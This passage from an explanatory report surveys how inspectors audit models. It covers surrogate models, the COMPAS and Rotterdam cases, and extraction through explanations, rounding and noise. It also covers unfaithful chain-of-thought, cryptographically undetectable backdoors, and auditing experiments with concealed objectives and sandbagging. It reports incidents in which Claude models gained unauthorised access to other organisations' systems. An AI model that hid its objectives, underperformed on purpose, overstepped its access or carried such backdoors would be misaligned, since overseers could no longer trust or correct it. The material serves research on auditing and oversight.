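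## Can an inspector recover the reasons behind a model's decisions?

An inspector can predict every decision in a set of records without knowing the rule that produced them, as copy A of the loan model showed earlier.

Suppose an inspector has a lender's past decisions but cannot send queries. In these records, everyone with a missed payment lives in the north of the city, and everyone else lives in the south. The lender refused all the northerners and approved all the southerners. At least four rules fit every decision: the lender could be refusing anyone with a missed payment, anyone in the north, anyone who meets either condition, or only those who meet both. To tell these four rules apart, the inspector would need the lender's decisions on two invented applicants, a northerner with no missed payment and a southerner with one.

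| Rule: refuse anyone who | Northerner, no missed payments | Southerner, one missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| has missed a payment | approve | refuse |
| lives in the north | refuse | approve |
| fits either description | refuse | refuse |
| fits both descriptions | approve | approve |

More records of the same kind would not help, because none of them describes either of these applicants. In real data, such features usually overlap only partly. The choice between the rules then depends on a few unusual records, and a typing error in one of them can lead to the wrong rule.

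### Fitting a readable model to another model's answers

Inspectors often try to find the rule by building a surrogate model. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes this as training a transparent model to mimic the inputs and outputs of an opaque one. The inspector gathers inputs, records the model's output for each, and chooses a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a table of points. The inspector then fits this form to the model's outputs, not to what later happened to the people concerned, and measures fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the model, on inputs kept out of the fitting.

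The share of matching answers works for yes-or-no decisions, but for scores researchers often use the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (S(x) − Ŝ(x))²)

Here S(x) is the model's score for person x and Ŝ(x) is the surrogate's. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 points give an RMSE of √6, or about 2.4.

High fidelity can mislead, since all four rules in the table have 100% fidelity on the lender's records. Fidelity is also an average, so it can hide errors on a small group. If the lender applies a special rule to 10 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate without that rule can reach 99% fidelity and still be wrong about all 10.

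Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for inspectors who cannot send queries. It needs a file with people's details, the model's scores and the real outcomes. The inspector fits one readable model to the scores and another to the outcomes, both of this form:

prediction = h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + …

Each h is a curve that shows how much one feature contributes to the prediction. The researchers sometimes added terms for pairs of features. Because each model adds these contributions together, the inspector can subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature such as age from the score model's. A positive difference at a given age suggests that the score treats people of that age as riskier than the outcomes justify, although the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

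The researchers first tried the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other signs. The surrogate recovered these weights from 126,457 records and gave every other feature zero. For a Chicago police score, the researchers supplied 16 features, eight of which the police said the score used. The surrogate gave weight only to those eight.

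They had much less success with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The table compares their additive surrogate with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is more flexible but hard to read.

| Score | Scale | Additive surrogate, RMSE | Random forest, RMSE | Additive error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York weapon score | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0% |
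| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 3% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 2–36 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 8% |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 22% |

The random forest did no better on COMPAS, so the readable form was probably not the problem. Adding 3,000 more people barely reduced the error. Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked facts COMPAS uses. To test this, they compared the errors of the two readable models, which should tend to fall on the same people if a missing fact affects both the score and the real outcomes. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

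### COMPAS: working back from the scores

Northpointe (now called equivant) kept the formula behind its COMPAS scores secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how the news organisation obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its reporters matched the people scored before trial with court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years.

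Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who reoffended, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had received a low score. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, so such a score indicated roughly the same risk for both groups.

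These findings describe behaviour, so they do not depend on how COMPAS calculates its scores. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important flaw in the outcome data the findings rely on, which came from files ProPublica had built to measure reoffending over two years.

ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to the scores and concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later offences. This regression is in effect a surrogate for the scoring formula, but it grouped age into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If the real score falls with age within a band, the estimated effect of race may include some of the effect of age, because race and age are correlated in these data.

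Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to isolate the effect of age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave this formula for the risk of violent reoffending, without the weights:

score = −w1 × age − w2 × age at first arrest + w3 × history of violence + w4 × vocation and education + w5 × history of noncompliance

Only the two age terms lower the score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone whose first arrest came at that age and who has zero on everything else. In a plot of scores against age, the lowest points should trace the effect of age alone, even if the researchers cannot see most of the questionnaire. (Strictly, they trace both age terms together, because for these people the two ages are the same.)

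Those points formed a bent line, not the straight one they would form if the formula in the guide were complete. Each extra year of age lowered the raw general risk score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The raw violence score fell by 0.205 a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 a year after 48.

This reconstruction assumes that the score is a sum of its terms, that nothing except age lowers it, and that the data include a lowest-risk person for most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check the last assumption against criminal records, but they had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

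Northpointe replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description and that the guide was not meant to cover variable transformations. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the three researchers took this as a sign that the company does transform age, though the company did not confirm their curve. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had used charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer. In an earlier dispute, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had corrected the common belief that the risk score uses all 137 questionnaire items, since most of them assess a defendant's needs.

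Whether COMPAS depends on race is still disputed. After subtracting the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race to a linear model of the general score reduced the error only from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. But a difference between groups can be large enough to matter and still reduce the error this little. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.22 points, and nothing else in the data explained the difference, adding the group to the model would reduce the error by the same amount. On the researchers' own curve, 0.22 points equals the effect of four years of age for a young adult.

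Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified. Rudin and colleagues object that a surrogate fitted to incomplete data attributes the effects of missing features to the visible ones. The objection is strong because Tan and colleagues' own test suggested that important features were missing.

Rudin and colleagues could find fault with ProPublica's regression because ProPublica had published its data and code. Outsiders could not check COMPAS in the same way. Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the wrong entry on his form, but without the formula he could not show that it had changed his score.

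### Rotterdam: running the model itself

In Rotterdam, journalists could examine a model directly instead of inferring it from its scores. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and it investigated those at the top. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for material on such systems, and only Rotterdam handed over the model file.

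*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the city also supplied the source code but withheld the training data to protect privacy. The city then accidentally disclosed the data in the code of a web page of charts. The data contained no names or phone numbers.

The model used 315 inputs and added up the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Nobody could read a rule directly from such a model, so the team ran experiments on it. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and compared the scores. This applies the same idea as inventing a northerner with no missed payments to every person in the data.

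| Comparison | People as recorded | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score compared with men's | 0.01 higher | almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents' share of the high-risk group, relative to their share of the data | almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Chance of a high-risk rating without the Dutch language requirement, compared with those who had met it | almost twice | more than 1.5 times |

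Other traits partly hid the effect of being a woman and accounted for most of the apparent effect of being a parent. In artificial data that the team generated to resemble the real records, men were slightly more likely to be flagged than women, yet changing a man to a woman still raised the score. An inspector with only a list of scores, like the one from Broward County, could have wrongly concluded that being a woman lowered the score.

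An inspector could have made these comparisons without the model file, given unlimited queries and realistic people to ask about, whom the training data supplied. The data also showed that the city had trained the model on only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, even though age influenced the score more than anything else. The source code contained a test for bias, which the city admitted it had never run.

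Changing one trait at a time can produce profiles that are very rare in reality, such as a parent over 60 with a small child, and it understates the effect of traits that several inputs capture. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. When the team changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as those with good Dutch.

Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the training data had committed fraud, so the journalists could show what raised a score but not whether the higher scores were accurate. ProPublica, by contrast, had outcomes but no model.

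### How explanations give a model away

A company that explains its decisions but keeps its model private can still reveal the model through those explanations. One common kind of explanation is the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights.

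The original loan model gives an applicant with an income of $50,000 and one missed payment a probability p of 0.622. The gradient of this probability is 0.188 for income and −0.353 for missed payments. Dividing both by p(1 − p), which is 0.235, gives the weights 0.8 and −1.5. The log-odds are 0.5, so the constant is 0.5 − 4 + 1.5 = −2. With the gradient as an explanation, the inspector needs only one query instead of the three needed earlier.

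For neural networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. A copy of a small digit-reading network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered inputs, which makes the explanations easier to read, gave practically no protection against copying. These query counts don't reflect the extra information that each query with gradients returns, since a gradient contains a number for every pixel. The researchers measured the copies' accuracy, not their fidelity to the original.

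A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have changed the decision. Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) note in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* that each query therefore gives the inspector a second input with a known outcome. If the lender always names the smallest sufficient change in income, this second input lies on the decision boundary. An applicant with $20,000 and no missed payments would learn that the limit is $25,000, which took 17 yes-or-no queries to find earlier. The inspector could then work out how much income offsets a missed payment from a second explanation, given to an applicant with one missed payment. The same information would help someone trying to copy the model.

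### Explanations chosen to mislead

A true explanation can omit the reason that matters. Suppose the lender also subtracts 1 from the log-odds of anyone who lives in the north. A northerner with an income of $30,000 and no missed payments scores −2 + 2.4 − 1 = −0.6 and is refused. The lender could truthfully tell this applicant that an income above $37,500 would have led to approval. Because the lender chooses which explanation to send, it need not mention that the same applicant would have been approved in the south, with a score of 0.4.

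A company can choose among surrogates in the same way. Rudin and colleagues found that for each model of COMPAS that included race, another without race was almost as accurate. Someone defending the score could present the model without race, and a critic could present the one with it. They also cite a study that searched all the close approximations of COMPAS for those that depended most and least on race. Reporting the range between those two extremes is more honest than presenting a single surrogate.

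A company may also say truthfully that its model has no input for race. Tan and colleagues warn that other inputs, such as income or education, can act as proxies for race. They therefore included race and sex as inputs to their surrogates to see whether the scores differed by race or sex.

An inspector should choose which cases to compare, whatever explanation the law entitles an applicant to. Requesting decisions on the same person, once as living in the north and once as living in the south, would immediately reveal the lender's rule.

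### Does a language model's stated reasoning report its reasons?

A language model's stated reasons may not describe what produced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the factors that caused the output. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

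Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

A stated reason can also be genuine but incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore requires the reasoning to include everything in the prompt that affected the answer. A lending model that wrote "refused because of a missed payment" would fail this requirement if the applicant's address had also affected the decision. The paper also requires that the reasoning determine the answer and that the model actually use it.

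An inspector can check such a statement with further queries. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which the factor given as decisive in the reasoning is changed, to see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For the lending model, the inspector would remove the missed payment and ask again. Because the answers vary, the inspector should run both versions many times and compare how often each is refused.

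*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A long mathematical derivation therefore probably deserves more trust than two sentences justifying a loan refusal, because the model might have refused the loan without writing them.

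*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that also found frequent unfaithfulness on ordinary prompts, which lack the artificial hints that researchers plant in tests. Another study it reviews found that a model's internal reasoning traces may be more faithful than its visible output. If so, an inspector who sees only a provider's summary has weaker evidence than one who can read the full trace.

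## Can an inspector find behaviour that rarely shows itself?

Suppose the lender's model also uses the amount requested, and approves anyone who asks for exactly $13,482.17 but follows its formula for everyone else. An inspector could recover the formula, check it against thousands of past decisions and find no disagreement, because nobody in the files asked for that amount. The inspector would miss the rule that somebody had a reason to hide. Permission to ask the model unlimited questions would not solve this, because the inspector cannot ask every possible question and does not know which one matters.

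### How many random prompts are enough?

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that n random prompts include at least one trigger: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of all prompts that trigger the behaviour. If that share is one in a million, the chances are:

| Random prompts | Chance of at least one trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
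| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

An inspector who sends n random prompts and never sees the behaviour can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. After a million harmless answers, the rate could still be three in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed language models answer billions a day. At three in a million, a model answering a billion prompts a day would show the behaviour 3,000 times daily.

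The arithmetic also assumes that the inspector's prompts resemble those of real users. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows constantly. Let ε be the share of test prompts that trigger the behaviour, δ the share in real use, and L the extra harm when it occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that no way of analysing the answers to m random test prompts can guarantee an average error in the estimated risk below

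(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test prompts but in a fifth of real prompts, and L is 1. Then with 100,000 test prompts, the worst-case error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

Inspectors can learn more from each prompt by measuring its chance of getting a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample rises as the sample grows, and that its negative logarithm is multiplied by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.1%. The negative logarithms are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it again gives 5.18, or 0.56%, for 10,000 prompts, and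 once more gives 3.89, or about 2%, for 100,000.

The researchers tested this on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments needed token probabilities, which many providers hide, and the researchers assumed that attackers do not adapt. The method also depends on risk rising gradually from one prompt to the next. It would not help an inspector find the lender's secret rule, because a request for $13,482.16 gets completely ordinary treatment and leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

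### When directed search helps

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible eight-token triggers. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²¹ years. But if the model's scores shift slightly with each correct token, the inspector can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one that moves the scores, and go on to the second. This search takes at most 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 queries. The halving search on the original loan model was fast for the same reason, since every answer showed which half of the range to keep.

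Deeper access provides more hints of this kind. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the searches that each kind of access allows. With queries alone, an inspector can write attacks by hand, run trial-and-error searches or try attacks that worked on other models. Token probabilities can guide a search even when the visible answer does not change. Gradients show which changes to the prompt would make the behaviour more likely, so the inspector does not have to test each change separately.

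An inspector who knows what traces a behaviour leaves can also search existing records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They happened during security tests that an error had connected to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. The company noticed this set only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation.

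Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs such as public internet addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search had failed because it left out relevant records. An inspector who receives only the records a developer selects would find such an omission hard to notice.

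### When no search helps

Directed search fails when a wrong guess rules out only itself. If a model answers "yes" to one secret input and "no" to every other, an inspector with N candidates may need N − 1 queries to find the secret input, whatever order they try the candidates in.

Srivastava extends this to triggers that a random-looking function scatters over a share ε of all inputs. Each query has only a chance ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the inspector has learned from earlier queries, so m queries succeed with probability at most mε. If one input in a million is a trigger, 1,000 carefully chosen prompts have at most a 0.1% chance of finding one, no better than 1,000 random prompts.

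Triggers scattered this way would, on average, be just as rare in real use, so they would do little harm by accident. They become dangerous if somebody knows where they are. Srivastava shows that this knowledge can come from a trapdoor, a secret that makes an otherwise infeasible calculation easy. Someone with the trapdoor could set off the behaviour at will, while an inspector without it would have almost no chance of distinguishing the model from a safe one.

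An entire function can be this hard to learn. Encryption software uses pseudorandom functions, which combine an input with a short secret key to produce an output that looks random. If such a function is secure, an inspector without the key could choose millions of inputs, see every output and still be unable to predict the output for a new input. The function is quick to compute, so a neural network could contain it. The attacks that recovered small ReLU networks therefore cannot work on every network. They succeeded on networks produced by ordinary training, which is unlikely to create a cryptographic function by chance. These limits matter mainly when someone may have built the model to deceive.

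### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

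The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A running time is feasible if it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the program may examine.

| Inspector's access | What the inspector cannot do | Models covered | Assumption |
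|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: any queries | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| White-box: weights, architecture and training data | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Models using random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are hard |
| White-box, as above | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a hidden, densely connected group in a random network is hard |

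The black-box backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a step to the model that checks whether some of the less important digits in an application make up a valid signature, and changes the decision if they do. An inspector limited to queries would have to forge a signature to see this happen. Even someone who had collected several altered applications could not produce a new one. An inspector with the model's code might notice the checking step, so this backdoor is safe only from black-box inspection.

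For the white-box backdoors, the firm runs the agreed training method on the real data and changes only the random numbers the method uses, replacing them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. These proofs cover two simple kinds of model, not large language models, but they rule out the claim that an inspector with the weights and training data can always find a backdoor.

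Undetectable backdoors also limit what testing can certify. Suppose a training method produced models whose answers never changed because of tiny alterations to the input. If an undetectable backdoor existed for that method, no feasible test could distinguish a backdoored model from a robust one, even though a tiny alteration to any input could change the backdoored model's answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the signature-based version can survive this. The bank could also add random noise to each application, which works only if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. Alternatively, the developer could prove that it ran the agreed training correctly, using random numbers that the bank supplied or that several independent parties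 generated together. This addresses the tampering directly, but it takes much more computing than ordinary training. It also works only for a standard training method, not when the bank is paying for the developer's expertise in designing a new one.

A treaty inspector may face this kind of adversary, because the inspected state could have built the model to pass inspection. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, but inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron emissions. A dormant behaviour in a model's weights has no comparable physical signal.

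### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Most hidden behaviour is unlikely to have cryptographic protection, and researchers have tested how well inspectors find the unprotected kind. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model that pursued high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers wanted. They had trained it to conceal this objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

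One technique from that study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal the model's objective, because the model may have learned to hide it only when speaking as the assistant. But results from a single model are little evidence of which techniques work in general, and the teams could not repeat the test once they knew the answer.

A second experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), concerned models that deliberately perform badly. In its trial round, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, one by imitating a much smaller model. A second team had 40 person-hours to identify the two underperforming models across eight tasks. For the final round, the first team also gave the honest models odd behaviours as distractions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to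 identify the underperforming models. This is plausible, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model cannot solve the problem or is holding back.

To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour to some models with conversations that demonstrated it and to others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models in place of human teams. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

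| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

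The three most successful tools were all black-box. Without the helper, another language model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. The agent never tried the raw-text technique in two thirds of the attempts where it was available.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training. The changes meant to make models honest often made them report faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

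Looking inside a model could still be decisive in individual cases. The agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts when it used ordinary chat. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into patterns that people can interpret, raised the number of successful attempts to 8 by drawing attention to AI regulation. Another white-box tool, which describes activations in words, raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise. However, when made to write users' messages, that model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and usually found the bias.

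These results are less favourable to ordinary black-box access than they appear, because the successful helpers needed control over the start of the model's replies or over the turn markers, which providers of closed models usually withhold. Many of the planted behaviours were also common, such as flattery, so the agent's difficulty was often in recognising them. In one case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

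*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and had an AI agent look for them. Using black-box methods, the agent tended to succeed more on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Inspectors who can read full reasoning traces therefore have a considerable advantage, but mainly against models that state their reasons.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

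Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Queries also cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, study the model's internals and train it further to see whether a dormant ability returns. In the earlier experiment, such training restored a model's recall of books. Development records help auditors decide where to look. If a programmer had written the rule about $13,482.17 into the lender's software, auditors would see it at once in the source code. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to report how much access they had, because a clean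 result means little without that information.

Google took the opposite position when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* offers a more moderate reply, treating black-box access as the minimum and examining when an audit needs more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and let auditors try situations that have not yet arisen. Deeper access does not replace these tests, because an auditor who found a suspicious pattern in the activations would still have to show that it affected the model's answers.

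*AuditBench* compares how well one agent used particular tools, while Casper and colleagues compare what each kind of access makes possible, so the *AuditBench* results do not necessarily support Google's side. Extra access can waste an inspector's limited time, as some of the tools did in *AuditBench*, but an inspector with the weights can still use all the simpler methods, such as sending queries. *How to train your model organism* similarly recommends that researchers test white-box methods together with black-box ones.

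Srivastava's calculations show how much inside access could help under good conditions. Suppose a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, correctly identifies 90% of the prompts that trigger the behaviour and 90% of those that don't. About 62,000 samples would then be enough to estimate the risk in real use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, even if the trigger almost never appeared in testing. But the inspector would also need prompts from real use. Srivastava's black-box inspector does not get those prompts, so the comparison with black-box testing is not entirely fair. The white-box backdoors also show that reliable probes cannot exist for every model.

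An inspector may need only queries to check a lender for discrimination, as NTIA noted, but cannot use them to prove that a model will never behave in a particular way. If the developer is dishonest, the inspector may be unable to prove this even with the weights and training data.

### Evidence withheld from the public

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims about undetected misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report judges that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The coverage arithmetic supports this distinction, since ordinary testing is much more likely to reveal a widespread problem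 than one with a rare trigger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined these claims in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

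They had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they depended on Anthropic to select and describe the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's check.

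In an earlier review of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that behaviours similar to those Anthropic had found might remain undetected. METR's confidence in the model rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Public use involves far more prompts than any test, but it reveals only the failures that somebody notices and reports.

METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important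 evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they cannot check that evidence.

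## How well do limits on outputs prevent copying?

Developers can make a model harder to copy by including less information in each answer, or by restricting who may ask and how often. Most of these limits slow copying but don't stop it. They also slow honest inspectors, who rely on the same answers.

### Rounding and yes-or-no answers

Three exact probabilities were enough to recover the loan model. If the lender rounds them to two decimals, they become 0.12, 0.23 and 0.03, with log-odds of −1.992, −1.208 and −3.476. Subtracting the first log-odds from the other two gives weights of about 0.78 and −1.48. The true values are 0.8 and −1.5, so this rounding hardly protects the model.

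Rounding to one decimal gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0. Zero has no logarithm, so the third equation disappears and the calculation fails. But the copier can search for the incomes at which the rounded answer changes. For applicants with no missed payments, it switches from 0.4 to 0.5 at $22,492, where the true probability is 45%, and from 0.5 to 0.6 at $27,508, where it is 55%. The log-odds at those two points are −0.20 and 0.20, so

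w1 = 0.401 / 0.5016 = 0.80

A third switching point, for applicants with one missed payment, gives w2. Finding each point to within a dollar takes 17 queries, for a total of 51 instead of three.

If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", there is one switching point per group of applicants instead of several, so the copier cannot recover the overall scale of the weights. For neural networks, returning only labels mainly increases the number of queries needed, to about 13 times as many in the earlier extraction of convolutional layers. Labels are also enough to train an ordinary copy.

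Similarly, withholding logits removed the cheap way to recover the last layer of OpenAI's language models, but it does not stop distillation, which needs only text. It also makes auditing harder, since token probabilities can help auditors forecast rare behaviour and identify which model they are testing.

### Noise that averages out

The lender could instead add a random amount to each probability, say with a standard deviation of five percentage points. One answer about the applicant whose true probability is 62% would then usually fall anywhere between 52% and 72%. If the lender draws new noise each time, the copier can ask the same question repeatedly and take the average. The typical error of an average of n answers is

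σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It falls to half a point after 100 answers and to a twentieth of a point after 10,000. Each further digit of precision costs the copier 100 times as many queries, which is expensive but possible.

The lender can make repeated questions useless by calculating the noise from the application itself, so that the same application always gets the same answer. But the copier can still ask about 100 applicants with incomes from $50,000 to $50,099, each of whom gets different noise. The true probability changes by less than 0.2 points across that range, so the average of their answers is nearly as informative as 100 answers about one person. To block this too, the lender would have to give similar applicants the same noise, which would put a lasting error in the answers they receive.

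| What the lender returns | Queries | What a copier recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability to six decimals | 3 | All three parameters, to four decimals |
| Probability to two decimals | 3 | Weights of about 0.78 and −1.48 |
| Probability to one decimal | About 51 | All three parameters, closely |
| Probability with new noise of five points each time | About 30,000 | Both weights, to within about 0.01 |
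| "Approve" or "refuse" | About 34 | Only how much income offsets a missed payment |

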